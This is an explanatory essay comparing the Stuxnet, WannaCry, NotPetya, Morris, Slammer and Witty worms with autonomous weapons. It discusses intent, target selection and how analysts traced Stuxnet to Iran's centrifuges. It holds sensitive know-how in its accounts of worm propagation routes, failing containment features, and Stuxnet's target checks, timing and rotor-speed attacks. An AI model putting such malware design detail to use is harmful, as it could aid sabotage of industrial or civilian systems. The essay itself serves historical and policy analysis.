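# Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya as precedents for the unintended effects of autonomous weapons

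## What does it mean for a worm or a weapon to act beyond its operators' intent?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between computers without a person directing each copy. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Examples include shipboard guns that fire automatically on incoming missiles and drones that circle an area until they detect a radar to attack. With both worms and autonomous weapons, people set a rule in advance and a machine applies it to cases they never see. Sometimes the machine damages something that none of the operators picked out. Outsiders then have to work out whether the operators wanted that damage, accepted it or failed to consider it.

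Investigators and governments have faced that problem with three pieces of malware, or malicious software. Antivirus researchers found Stuxnet in June 2010. It was apparently meant to wreck the centrifuges with which Iran enriched uranium at Natanz, but by that autumn it had reached about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. WannaCry, which broke out on 12 May 2017, was ransomware that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment in Bitcoin, apparently for extortion. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but its apparent aim was to cripple organisations in Ukraine. It also disabled the networks of multinational companies such as the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck.

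### How worms and autonomous weapons work

A worm is a complete program that runs on its own, whereas a virus must attach itself to an existing file or program to spread. One released copy of a worm can infect thousands of machines within minutes, according to IEEE, a professional body for engineers.

Most worms have two working parts. One spreads the program, often using an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. The other, the payload, does the damage. TechTarget's *Computer worm* describes how WannaCry, once running on a computer, searched the network for machines that answered requests in SMBv1, an old Windows protocol for sharing files, and spread through those. Its payload encrypted files on the computers it infected.

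A worm can follow one rule for spreading and another for running its payload. It may copy itself to any machine with the right flaw but use a target check, which lets the payload run only on a system that matches a stored description. Stuxnet had such a check, so most of the computers it infected carried the program without being sabotaged. A worm can therefore reach a computer without damaging it, and its operators may have intended the infection but not the damage.

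An autonomous weapon senses its physical surroundings, while a worm probes a network. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Once the weapon is activated, its sensors register things such as heat, shape, speed, weight or radio signals. It applies force when the readings fit its target profile, the description of objects or signals that people have set it to attack. The user does not know in advance which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. None of this requires artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as simple autonomous weapons.

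Governments use a longer and less settled definition. On 4 September 2026 a UN expert group agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by a human operating it. This covers any system that can do these things, whatever its designers intended. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that a literal reading might include sensors and software merely because they could feed data to a weapon. The description is not law, and in November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous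 weapons* (2026). They gave the experts two more years to draft a text and left its legal form open.

### Why compare code with weapons at all?

Worms and autonomous weapons are defined in very similar terms. A 1996 report from Carnegie Mellon University's computer security centre, quoted by TechTarget, defined worms as programs that spread "with no human intervention after they are started". The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), defines them as weapons that, after activation, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".

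The same directive leaves out autonomous cyber systems, apparently for practical reasons rather than because they were judged different in kind from robotic ones. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Vignard drew on people familiar with the drafting, who said that working through the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed a policy the department urgently needed for robotic systems. Vignard also found that the UN discussed cyber operations and autonomous weapons in separate forums with almost no experts in common, although computer code is what makes conventional weapons more autonomous.

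The comparison is also practical because outsiders can study the three outbreaks in detail. They left code that anyone with the skill could take apart, victims in many countries, and years of public argument about who was responsible and what they wanted. A strike by an autonomous weapon may leave much less for outsiders to examine. The comparison has limits, most obviously that a missile does not copy itself, but investigators would need to ask almost the same questions about an autonomous weapon as they did about the malware.

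### The questions inside "who did it?"

An invented case helps to separate them. Suppose a government wants to stop the pumps at an enemy naval fuel depot. A contractor writes a worm whose target check looks for one model of pump controller. An intelligence officer plants the worm on a maintenance laptop, and a minister has approved the operation. A week later the pumps stop at the depot. They also stop at a city waterworks, which uses the same controller, and part of the city loses its water. "Who did it?" now covers at least five questions:

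- Who wrote the code?
- Who released it?
- Who ordered the operation?
- What did those people mean the worm to hit?
- Did they mean the harm at the waterworks?

The first three questions concern authorship and the last two concern intent. Even the first question may have more than one answer, because the contractor may have used an exploit that somebody else developed and then sold or lost. Whoever first developed such a component is its capability originator, and may never have heard of the depot.

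Attribution, the finding that a given actor was responsible, usually answers only some of these questions. Technical evidence might tie the worm to the contractor's earlier work without showing that the minister approved anything. A foreign government might have intercepted messages that prove the minister's approval but not know what anyone expected to happen at the waterworks. When a government announces that a rival state "carried out" an attack, readers can easily assume that this answers all five questions, though the evidence may bear on only two or three.

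The answers can also differ from person to person. The contractor may have known that waterworks use this controller and never mentioned it. In that case the operation has no single state of mind, and anyone assessing intent first has to specify whose intent they mean.

### Grades of intent

The five versions of the story below involve the same worm, depot and waterworks, and differ only in what the team knew.

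In the first, the team intended the harm at the waterworks because it wanted the city to lose its water. The depot was a second target or a cover story.

Suppose instead that the team wanted only the depot. It had a maintenance contractor's schedule showing that the same laptop was taken to both sites, and a parts list showing that both used the same controller. The team was practically certain that the water would stop and regretted this, but went ahead, so the harm was *foreseen and accepted*.

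A less informed team might have known that other sites in the region used the controller, but not which ones or whether the worm could reach them. If an engineer raised this at a meeting and the team still released the worm on schedule without checking, the team *recklessly risked* the harm.

In the fourth version, the team *negligently missed* the danger. No one thought of it, but the manufacturer listed the waterworks as a customer on its website, and a competent team would have checked there.

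Finally, suppose the team did look, and correctly found that the waterworks used a different model of controller. The night before the release, one of the waterworks' controllers failed, and a technician replaced it with a spare borrowed from the depot. No reasonable check would have caught that, so the harm was *unforeseeable*.

The first four grades roughly follow the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which sorts the mental element of crimes into purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Each grade applies to a particular harm, not to a whole operation. In the third version, for example, the team aimed at the depot and was reckless about the waterworks.

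Acceptance differs from recklessness in how sure the team was that the effect would occur. Recklessness differs from negligence in whether anyone on the team thought of the risk at all, which outsiders can seldom observe directly. Whether an effect was unforeseeable or the team was negligent depends on what a competent team would have checked, and that standard changes with experience. A team that released a fast-spreading worm today could hardly call worldwide spread unforeseeable, since WannaCry and NotPetya are publicly documented.

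The Pentagon's term for the bad outcome, "unintended engagement", is coarser. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reproduces the definition from the department's 2012 directive. It covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend as targets, as well as collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. By implication, it excludes civilian harm that a commander foresaw and lawfully accepted. Because the term applies whether the cause was recklessness, negligence or bad luck, calling a strike an unintended engagement does not establish how much blame its operators deserve.

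### Three choices about a target

A further complication for weapons is that "the target" can mean three things: the class of target, the area and time of the attack, or the individual object. A soldier who fires a guided missile at a particular tank chooses all three. An operator who launches an autonomous weapon chooses the class and, within limits, the area and time, but leaves the individual object to the machine. Even the choice of area and time is loose. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British disarmament group Article 36, describes attacks in which the planners do not specify times and places for the use of force.

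The Israeli-made Harpy, a drone that destroys radars by diving into them, is a working example. Its operators can launch it into a designated area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, picks up radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals. It dives when it confirms a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), people decided that active hostile radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and set how confident a match must be, while the weapon collects the readings, assesses the match and selects the radar it will hit.

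A person who launches a Harpy intends to hit a hostile radar in a given area, but not any particular one. Operators don't choose the specific object in any successful Harpy strike, so the fact that they didn't choose it can't by itself show that something went wrong. A strike goes beyond their intent if it violates a choice they did make, or hits something they would have refused to hit had they seen it.

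Suppose operators send such a weapon to attack enemy air-defence radars inside a ten-kilometre square for two hours. A navigation fault carries it across a border, where it destroys a neutral country's radar because that radar is the same model and matches the stored signals. On another day, it stays inside the square and dives on a civilian weather radar whose signal resembles an entry in its library. On a third day, it hits an enemy air-defence radar inside the square and within the two hours, but the radar is beside a school full of refugees. That strike fits the target type and area the operators chose, yet no operator watching a camera feed would have made it.

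Only the first of these requires a component to fail. Scharre stresses that autonomous systems do exactly what they are programmed to do, whether or not it suits the situation, and he counts any departure from the operators' intent as a loss of control.

A target profile is only a proxy for the class of objects that the operators intend to hit. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. The bus looks the same to a sensor in both uses. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because their status is much less likely to change between launch and impact.

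The distinction between the first and third choices also determines what counts as an autonomous weapon. The chair of the UN expert group explained the agreed text at a meeting in September 2026, which has an automatic UN transcript but no official record. The chair distinguished between a specific group of targets that military staff have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, and a general class within which the system decides what to attack. Letting the system choose within a class does not exclude a weapon from the definition.

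Worms fit the same scheme, though unevenly. A worm's target check serves as its target profile and can be extremely narrow. But unless the developers add a containment feature, such as an end date or a limit on copies, only the reach of the networks and the supply of vulnerable machines limit the area and time over which the worm operates.

Lawyers disagree about how much an operator must establish before letting the machine choose its targets. The ICRC holds that when users activate a weapon, they must be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Sari replies in the Lieber Institute piece that this is impossible, because at activation there is no particular object to verify. An operator can know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object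 a sensor later detects is a launcher or an ice-cream van, so the machine has to do some of the checking after launch.

The disagreement affects how to judge a bad strike. By the ICRC's standard, a commander who activates the weapon without considering a foreseeable kind of mistake has fallen short, whatever the machine then does. Sari would let operators delegate a check to the system only if they can anticipate how it will perform the check and can account for its performance afterwards. An inquiry using Sari's test would look first at what the operators knew about the machine, and then at what they knew about the place where they sent it.

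## Why does self-copying code reach computers nobody chose?

A worm spreads to any vulnerable machine it can reach, but its author may care which country the machine is in or which ministry owns it. The worm can test directly whether a computer responds and whether an exploit works on it, but not which country it is in or who owns it. An author who wants to limit the spread by country or owner must therefore use a proxy, such as a language setting or a range of network addresses.

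### Routes from one computer to the next

The simplest way for a worm to spread is to generate internet addresses at random and send its exploit to each of them, which is called random scanning. Slammer, which broke out on 25 January 2003, spread this way among computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. The worm was 376 bytes and fitted into one packet of data. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that an infected computer did not have to wait for replies and could send out copies as fast as its connection allowed.

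Other worms mostly try addresses close to the infected machine's. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes Code Red II, which in August 2001 sent seven in eight of its infection attempts to addresses that began with the same digits as the infected machine's. Such addresses often belong to one organisation, so a single copy that got past a firewall could quickly infect the computers behind it.

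Stuxnet spread partly through removable drives, which carry a worm wherever their owners take them, including to computers with no network connection. A technician who uses one memory stick at three sites links those sites in a way that no network map would show.

A worm that steals or guesses passwords can spread between computers where the same people have accounts, even if the software on those computers has no flaws. The worm that Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released on 2 November 1988 guessed passwords on each infected computer and tried them on other machines where the same users had accounts. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports that it got into one workstation at MIT's Statistics Center through a guest account with a weak password and the account of a former staff member, and from there infected every computer in the centre.

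A worm's author can also combine routes. Nimda, in September 2001, apparently used at least five, including email attachments, shared folders and the back doors that Code Red II had left on computers it infected. Staniford and colleagues note that many firewalls let email through untouched, which gave Nimda a way into internal networks where its other methods worked. An author who has worked out which computers each route can reach may still not foresee which ones a combination of routes can reach.

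### How fast random scanning grows

Staniford and colleagues fitted a short equation to the Code Red outbreak of July 2001. Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected. Then

di/dt = K · i · (1 − i)

K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine can find and infect per unit of time at the start, when few others are infected. New infections are proportional to i, the share of vulnerable machines already infected, because every infected machine searches for more, and to 1 − i because reaching a machine that already has the worm adds no new infection. The share grows exponentially at first and levels off as the worm runs out of uninfected machines.

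For a worm that picks addresses at random, K depends on two quantities. The internet's older addressing system has 2^32 addresses, about 4.3 billion, so

K = scan rate × vulnerable machines ÷ 2^32

Neither equation has a term for who owns a machine or where it is.

Moore and colleagues recorded about 75,000 addresses infected by Slammer, so about one random address in 57,000 led to a vulnerable machine. They estimated that each copy made some 4,000 scans a second in the early phase, which means an infected computer found a vulnerable one roughly every 14 seconds. K, the rate at which each infected computer finds victims, is therefore 0.07 per second. During exponential growth, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by K, or 9.9 seconds. This is shorter than 14 seconds because each new victim starts scanning at once.

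The measured doubling time was 8.5 seconds, give or take one, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). The gap is small and has an obvious possible cause. The 75,000 was a minimum, because bugs in the worm hid some infected machines from the researchers' sensors. About 88,000 vulnerable machines at the same scan rate would give 8.5 seconds. (The same report gives an initial rate of seven infections a minute per copy, which only fits if it counts doublings. K itself would be about 4.9 a minute.)

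Starting from one machine, the equation predicts that Slammer would infect half of the 75,000 machines in about two minutes and forty seconds. Its actual scanning rate peaked after about three minutes, at roughly a fifth of what 75,000 unhindered copies would have reached, because its traffic had filled the networks. It still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began blocking its traffic within the hour, but by then almost all vulnerable machines were already infected.

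The model assumes that the worm is equally likely to try any address, that no firewalls block it and that nobody repairs anything during the outbreak. These assumptions fit Slammer's first few minutes quite well, but they fit poorly for a worm that prefers nearby addresses and don't apply at all to spread through drives or passwords.

### The Morris worm's check against reinfection

An author who knows roughly how many machines have a flaw can do this kind of sum before releasing the code. Morris apparently got his wrong. The German computing magazine Computerwoche quotes the internet security expert Steven Bellovin as saying that Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth".

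According to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted to demonstrate weak security with a worm that spread widely without drawing attention. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so he had each arriving copy check whether another was already running there and stay off if the answer was yes. But administrators might program their machines to give a false yes, so Morris made the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh yes.

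Morris underestimated how often the worm would try to infect computers that already had it. As it spread, more infected machines kept trying the same computers, and one that received seventy attempts would end up with about ten extra copies, each of which then tried other machines. Morris had also counted on routine shutdowns, every week or two, to clear out the accumulated copies. That might have been enough at the rate of reinfection he expected.

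Eichin and Rochlis found that the check was unlikely to work even without the one-in-seven rule. If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, none found an earlier copy, and all but one became immune to later checks. On a slow or busy machine, the exchange between copies could time out, and the new copy kept running. Extra copies slowed the machine, so each failure made the next one more likely. Even a copy that was going to quit gathered its lists of hosts and users and tried the easy passwords before it stopped.

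Morris and a friend at Harvard then arranged an anonymous message telling administrators how to stop the worm. But many sites had shut down their mail because the worm was coming in through it. Eichin and Rochlis say one relay delayed the message by 20 hours, and judging by the routing stamps they reproduce, it appears to have taken about two days to reach MIT.

Morris declined an interview with Cornell's inquiry, so its account of his motives was partly guesswork. The inquiry found "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences, as Meredith reported in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (1989). Morris had thought of almost exactly the harm that occurred, so he was not simply inattentive, but he seems to have believed he had prevented it. Whether he was reckless or merely careless depends on how much he doubted his safeguard. The appeals court did not need to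 decide this, because it held that the law required intent only for the break-in and not for the damage.

### Victims who look chosen

A worm that scans at random can still infect some countries far more than others, because it finds most of its victims wherever the vulnerable software is most common. About 43% of Slammer's victims were in the United States, 12% in South Korea and 6% in China, but South Korea's share does not imply that anyone targeted it. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) gives the same explanation for Witty, which attacked security products from Internet Security Systems (ISS), an American company. The United States had far more victims than any other country because ISS did less business abroad.

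Bugs can also make a worm's spread look targeted. Slammer's author made mistakes in the random number generator, so each copy went through only part of the address space and skipped whole blocks of about 65,000 addresses. An investigator with a single infected computer might have concluded that the worm was designed to spare certain organisations. Moore and colleagues worked out that the gaps should even out across many copies, since each started from a different number. An early version of Code Red had a worse fault, because all its copies worked through the same fixed sequences of addresses. Machines near the start of a sequence would have been attacked repeatedly, as though they had been chosen deliberately.

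Specialists disagreed about whether the Witty worm started from a list of targets. It broke out on 19 March 2004 and overwrote random parts of its victims' disks. Shannon and Moore's sensors recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, although only about 12,000 computers in the world were vulnerable. They put the odds of a single copy finding so many by chance at less than one in 10^607, and concluded that the worm's author had started from a prepared list or from machines the author already controlled.

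In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) traced 110 of the Witty worm's early victims to one US military installation. They also found a bug that kept the worm from ever generating about 10% of addresses, yet twelve of the machines infected in the first ten seconds had such addresses. They concluded that the worm's author had deliberately targeted a military base and speculated that the author was an ISS insider.

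Errata Security's *Witty Worm* (2014) argues that the odds calculation was wrong to assume that a worm can hit each vulnerable machine at only one address. Some ISS products monitored all the traffic on a network link, and a packet sent to any address on that link could infect the monitor. The US Army used such monitors to watch huge blocks of addresses. It managed them through an address range belonging to Fort Huachuca in Arizona, although the monitors were spread across the Army's network. If they covered a tenth of the internet, as Errata Security estimates, about one random packet in ten would have hit one, whereas finding one of 12,000 ordinary machines would have taken about 360,000 packets on average.

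Errata Security could also count the first victims from the data in Witty's packets. The program that launched Witty sent packets of 647 bytes, whereas infected machines sent at least 768 bytes and filled the difference with whatever was in memory. Every later copy inherited those 121 bytes of filler. If the attack had started with a list of a hundred machines, the recorded traffic should have contained about a hundred different versions of the filler, but it contained two.

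That is better evidence than the timing because it bears directly on how many machines the author infected first. Kumar and colleagues themselves accepted that link monitors could explain some of the early infections. The author could in theory have forged the filler, and ruling that out would require the Army's records of its monitors. Still, the military list probably never existed, although it was the best-known thing about Witty for ten years.

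Even a genuine list would not have proved what the author intended. Two years earlier, Staniford and colleagues had described using such a list to get through the slow start of an outbreak, ideally with well-connected machines. An author might choose the first victims for their bandwidth, without caring who owned them.

### How containment features fail

Some worm writers build limits into their code, and investigators later treat these limits as clues to intent. But the limits are hard to get right, partly because a writer cannot test a worm on the whole internet before releasing it. Kumar and colleagues observe that nearly all large worms have had significant bugs.

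The July 2001 version of Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight, but computers with wrong clocks kept it alive, and it spread again on 1 August, when its code allowed it to resume. By that first midnight, it had already found most of the servers it would ever find. An end date can work as written, and Code Red II did stop on schedule after two months. But an end date only limits how long a worm runs, so it is of little use against one that finishes spreading in ten minutes.

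A copy limit usually applies to each copy separately, as Stuxnet's did for removable drives, so it does not cap the total. If every copy may make three more, the tenth generation alone contains 59,049 copies. Capping the total would require all the copies to share a count, and Morris could not get copies of his worm to coordinate reliably even on a single computer.

WannaCry had a feature that worked as a remote stop. Before doing anything else, it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it quit if it got an answer. A researcher registered the address on the first day, which stopped much of the spread. This did not protect computers that could not reach the address directly, or restore files that the worm had already encrypted. A remote stop also needs a working network and someone who acts in time. Slammer spread too fast for anyone to do so, and the disruption from Morris's worm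 delayed his warning. Attackers also have a reason to avoid a reliable stop signal, because defenders can use any they discover, and Morris weakened his own check for that reason.

A target check holds back only the payload, but the spread can do harm by itself. Slammer had no malicious payload, yet its traffic disrupted cash machines at Bank of America and emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington. Morris's worm could run on only two types of computer, but other types still used up processing time trying to assemble it. The check's stored description of its target may also match machines the author never had in mind, like the waterworks' pump controllers in the invented case.

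Most computers have no dependable record of where they are, so it is hard to confine a worm within a geographic boundary. A worm restricted to addresses at Fort Huachuca would have hit Army equipment at other bases. Even with hindsight, Moore and colleagues could not assign 7% of Slammer's victims to a country. Language and time-zone settings are no better, because they show what a user selected. A company's internal network may also connect an office inside the boundary to dozens outside it.

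Anyone who obtains a copy of the code can also remove its limits. The early version of Code Red infected few machines because a bug made it try fixed sequences of addresses, and that bug was in effect its only limit. Six days after that version was discovered, a nearly identical one appeared with the bug fixed and infected more than 359,000 computers in a day.

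## How did analysts work out Stuxnet's target after it had spread worldwide?

Analysts identified Stuxnet's target mainly from its code. The locations of infected computers showed little more than that someone was interested in Iran. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm on 17 June 2010, and researchers at first took it for a spying tool. Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book about Stuxnet, explained why at a congressional hearing in July 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Fully Operational*, 2026). The worm searched every computer it infected for Step 7, the software engineers use to program Siemens industrial controllers, and a spy who wanted to copy factory designs would have done the same.

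### Where the infections were

An infected computer with internet access sent one of two web servers its name, addresses and Windows version, and whether it had Step 7. On 20 July 2010 the American antivirus company Symantec began monitoring that traffic. According to iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, Symantec had obtained permission to redirect the two web addresses to its centre in Dublin. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with external internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% of the computers were in Iran.

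The count left out infected machines that could not reach the servers, probably including the ones that mattered most to the operators. New reports from Iran stopped on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked the connections. There is no firm figure for the total, and other estimates range from hundreds of thousands to Zetter's "millions".

Even a complete map of infections could not have identified the target plant, because it would mostly have shown where someone released the worm, not where the payload was meant to run. The worm's search for Siemens's Step 7 software did not narrow the list of possible targets much either, because Siemens had supplied a great deal of control equipment to Iran.

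The most popular early guess was Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station on the Gulf coast. The security writer Bruce Schneier traced that theory to Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control systems, who had called it "highly speculative". It rested largely on Iran's high number of infections and on Bushehr being a tempting target. Schneier doubted that Iran even had more infections than any other country. Iranian officials then acknowledged infected PCs at a nuclear power plant in the south-west, Computerworld reported that autumn. This was weak evidence for the theory, because tens of thousands of Iranian PCs had the worm by then and almost any large site would have had some of them.

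Symantec suggested that Stuxnet's target was a gas pipeline or a power plant. Its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, by Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien, still included that suggestion in the summary of the February 2011 edition, although later pages of the same edition discussed centrifuges.

### The log inside each copy

Whenever Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the time and the names of the computer and its company network to a list it carried with it. Each new copy kept the whole list and added its own entry, so a single file from an office in Russia might list every machine on the path back to the first.

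By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 different samples of three versions, compiled on 22 June 2009, 1 March 2010 and 14 April 2010. The logs covered about 12,000 infections, all of which traced back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Symantec did not name the organisations, referring to them as Domains A to E.

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky collected more than 2,000 Stuxnet files over two years and named the five organizations in *Stuxnet* (2014). It started with the network names in the logs. "Behpajooh" was the name of a company, but "ISIE" took much longer to identify. Kaspersky considered an Iranian society of industrial engineers and a Russian firm before it settled on a company in Isfahan that builds control systems for steelworks and power stations.

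| Domain | First infections, by Symantec's dates | Kaspersky's identification |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23 June 2009, 26 April 2010 | Foolad Technic, Isfahan (high certainty) |
| B | 28 June 2009, 23 March 2010, 13 May 2010 | Behpajooh, Isfahan |
| C | 7 July 2009 | Neda Industrial Group ("beyond any doubt") |
| D | 19 July 2009 (Kaspersky has 7 July) | Control-Gostar Jahed, Tehran (near certainty) |
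| E | 11 May 2010, on three computers | Kalaye Electric or Kala Naft (unresolved) |

The first four firms all worked on industrial control systems. For Domain E, Kaspersky thought Kalaye Electric was the more likely candidate because Iran had developed and tested its centrifuges there. That reason holds only if centrifuges were the target, so the choice of Kalaye can't be used as evidence that they were.

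The two companies also disagree about how the worm first got in. Symantec thought a removable drive might have carried it, and attributed the three infections at Domain E to one USB stick used in three computers. Two of those infections are 17 seconds apart by the victims' own clocks, which leaves little time to move a stick between computers, though the clocks may have disagreed. Kaspersky argues that a stick is almost impossible in the case of Foolad Technic, because the worm infected its first computer there twelve hours after it was compiled, and nobody could have carried a stick from its makers to Isfahan in that time.

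Kaspersky's argument doesn't rule out a USB stick, because the attackers could have sent the file over the internet to an agent in Iran, who then copied it to one. The twelve-hour figure may also be wrong, since Symantec warns that time zones or badly set clocks could distort any of these intervals. At the other organisations the delay was between six and 28 days, which was long enough for the attackers to have used a stick.

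The logs cover roughly an eighth of the computers that Symantec counted, and almost all the samples were of the 2010 versions. The logs show where the recovered copies began, but if someone infected another organisation and nobody recovered a descendant of that copy, that infection would be missing. Symantec reasoned that the real target must be close to those five organisations, because the worm spread mostly within local networks. But these contractors served steel, cement, oil and power companies, so many of their customers could still have been the target.

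### What the payload checked for

The payload was meant for a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as motors and valves. The 2009 and 2010 versions first checked for a particular Siemens controller, the S7-315, with a card for an industrial network called Profibus. The code then searched the controller's configuration for two device identification numbers and counted how often they appeared. If the combined count was below 33, it left the controller alone.

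In November 2010 Symantec announced that the numbers belonged to frequency converters made by Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Tehran. A Dutch Profibus expert who had answered its public appeal helped identify them. A frequency converter controls the speed of an electric motor by changing the frequency of its current.

The converters also had to be running between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second). Few industrial processes need motors that fast. Symantec said it was not an expert on industrial control, but it ruled out a conveyor belt in a packaging plant. It also noted that the United States restricts exports of efficient converters that run above 600 hertz, because they can be used to enrich uranium.

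Once the check had succeeded, the payload waited. According to the Symantec dossier, it kept a counter that started at 1,187,136, rose by at most 60 a minute while the converters ran normally, and had to reach 2,299,104. The shortest first wait was therefore

(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) ÷ 60 = 18,533 minutes, or just under 13 days.

Two hours later the payload drove the motors up to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then let normal operation resume. The counter went back to zero, so the next wait was at least 26.6 days. The payload then took 50 minutes to cut the frequency to 2 hertz, almost a standstill, and bring it back up to 1,064 hertz. The two attacks then alternated about once a month.

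Analysts disagree about how the worm hid its speed attack from the operators. Symantec and Zetter describe it as replaying normal readings it had recorded earlier. Langner says in *To kill a centrifuge*, published three years after the worm's discovery, that only a different, older attack routine did so. In his account, the worm suspended the plant's control program during the speed attack, so the stored speed values stopped updating and any display would have kept showing the last normal figure. The operators would have seen much the same thing in either case.

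Analysts could tell directly from the code that Stuxnet was built for sabotage, because it waited for weeks, forced motors to abnormal speeds and concealed the changes. Nobody has seriously disputed that conclusion since. Analysts had to work out separately which motors its makers meant to target.

### From motors to centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin rotor, so that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. Iran's standard model was the IR-1, which it had copied from a Pakistani design. Albright and Stricker (2010), of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, compared the worm's frequencies with the IR-1's in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*. They reported that, according to knowledgeable officials, the IR-1's nominal frequency was 1,064 hertz. One official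 added that Iran often ran the machines at 1,002 hertz because fewer broke.

The higher figure, 1,410 hertz, also fitted. The speed of a rotor's wall is

speed = π × diameter × frequency

Albright and Stricker give a wall speed of 334 metres per second at 1,064 hertz, which implies a rotor about 10 centimetres across. At 1,410 hertz the wall moves at 443 metres per second, about the most the aluminium could withstand. Slowing the rotor was also risky, because it vibrates as it passes through certain critical speeds and can break.

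But Albright and Stricker argued that this was not yet enough to show that Iran's centrifuge plants were the target. The same kind of converter also drives high-speed vacuum pumps, for instance, and nobody outside Iran knew whether Fararo Paya supplied the enrichment programme.

Better evidence came from similarities between Stuxnet's code and the layout of the plant. At Natanz, Iran connected its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, and the gas passed through 15 stages in each. Stuxnet contained a second payload for a larger Siemens controller, the S7-417, which was inactive in the 2009 and 2010 versions. Symantec found that this payload was designed for six groups of 164 devices and divided each group into 15 clusters. The clusters held 2, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 20, 24, 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 devices.

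The second payload would have acted on 110 of the 164 devices, including every device in the first two clusters and the last two, but none of the 24 in the tenth. Langner, who by then had concluded that the target was Natanz, explained this pattern by how a centrifuge cascade works. Gas enters at the tenth stage and leaves at the two ends. If the valves at the ends close while the feed stays open, the pressure rises until it strains the rotors. The same choice of valves would be hard to explain in a pipeline or a power station. Langner supported his reading of the plant with official press photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008, in which the monitoring screens show a coloured dot for each centrifuge.

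The speed attack also fits a cascade, though less closely. Each Profibus card served 31 converters, and Stuxnet allowed for up to six cards, although Siemens recommended no more than four. Five cards would serve 155 converters, too few for a cascade with one for each of its 164 centrifuges, but six would serve 186. But the check required only 33 converters, so another installation with the same equipment and speeds could in principle have passed it.

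None of this evidence distinguishes Natanz from another enrichment plant with the same layout. In 2014 Kaspersky still left open whether the centrifuges were at Natanz, at Fordow (Iran's other enrichment plant) or somewhere else. Langner suggests that the worm's wide spread could have helped its makers discover secret sites.

### The older version that hardly spread

Symantec's February 2011 dossier judged the second payload unfinished because a missing function left the code unable to build a block of data it needed. The blog post *Symantec dossier updated v14* (2011) reported that Langner's team, which was studying the same code, disagreed on several points. Langner's first ideas about the timing of the two attacks were also wrong. He initially assumed that they ran together, and then that the simple speed attack came before the elaborate valve attack.

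Two years later Symantec found an older version, which *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes in detail. Someone had submitted this version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody had recognised it. It contained a working version of the missing valve attack, which the makers had finished first and disabled later.

The old version's target check was also much more specific. It read the labels that a plant's engineers had given to their equipment, which had to follow a format such as PV-A21-8-160, for a valve on centrifuge 160 of cascade 8 in module A21. The module had to be one of A21 to A28, and public descriptions of Natanz mention modules A24, A26 and A28. The labels also had to match the 15 stages, with the right number of centrifuges in each. Few factories would number their rooms and valves this way, though thousands may own the same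 Siemens controller. This match with the plant's own naming scheme, rather than any count of victims, is the best evidence that the makers wrote the code for Natanz.

This evidence applies directly only to the older version. But the 2009 and 2010 versions still contained the disabled routine, with the same cascade layout, and their active payload attacked rotor speeds that suit the IR-1. The later versions could have had a different target, but this is not very likely.

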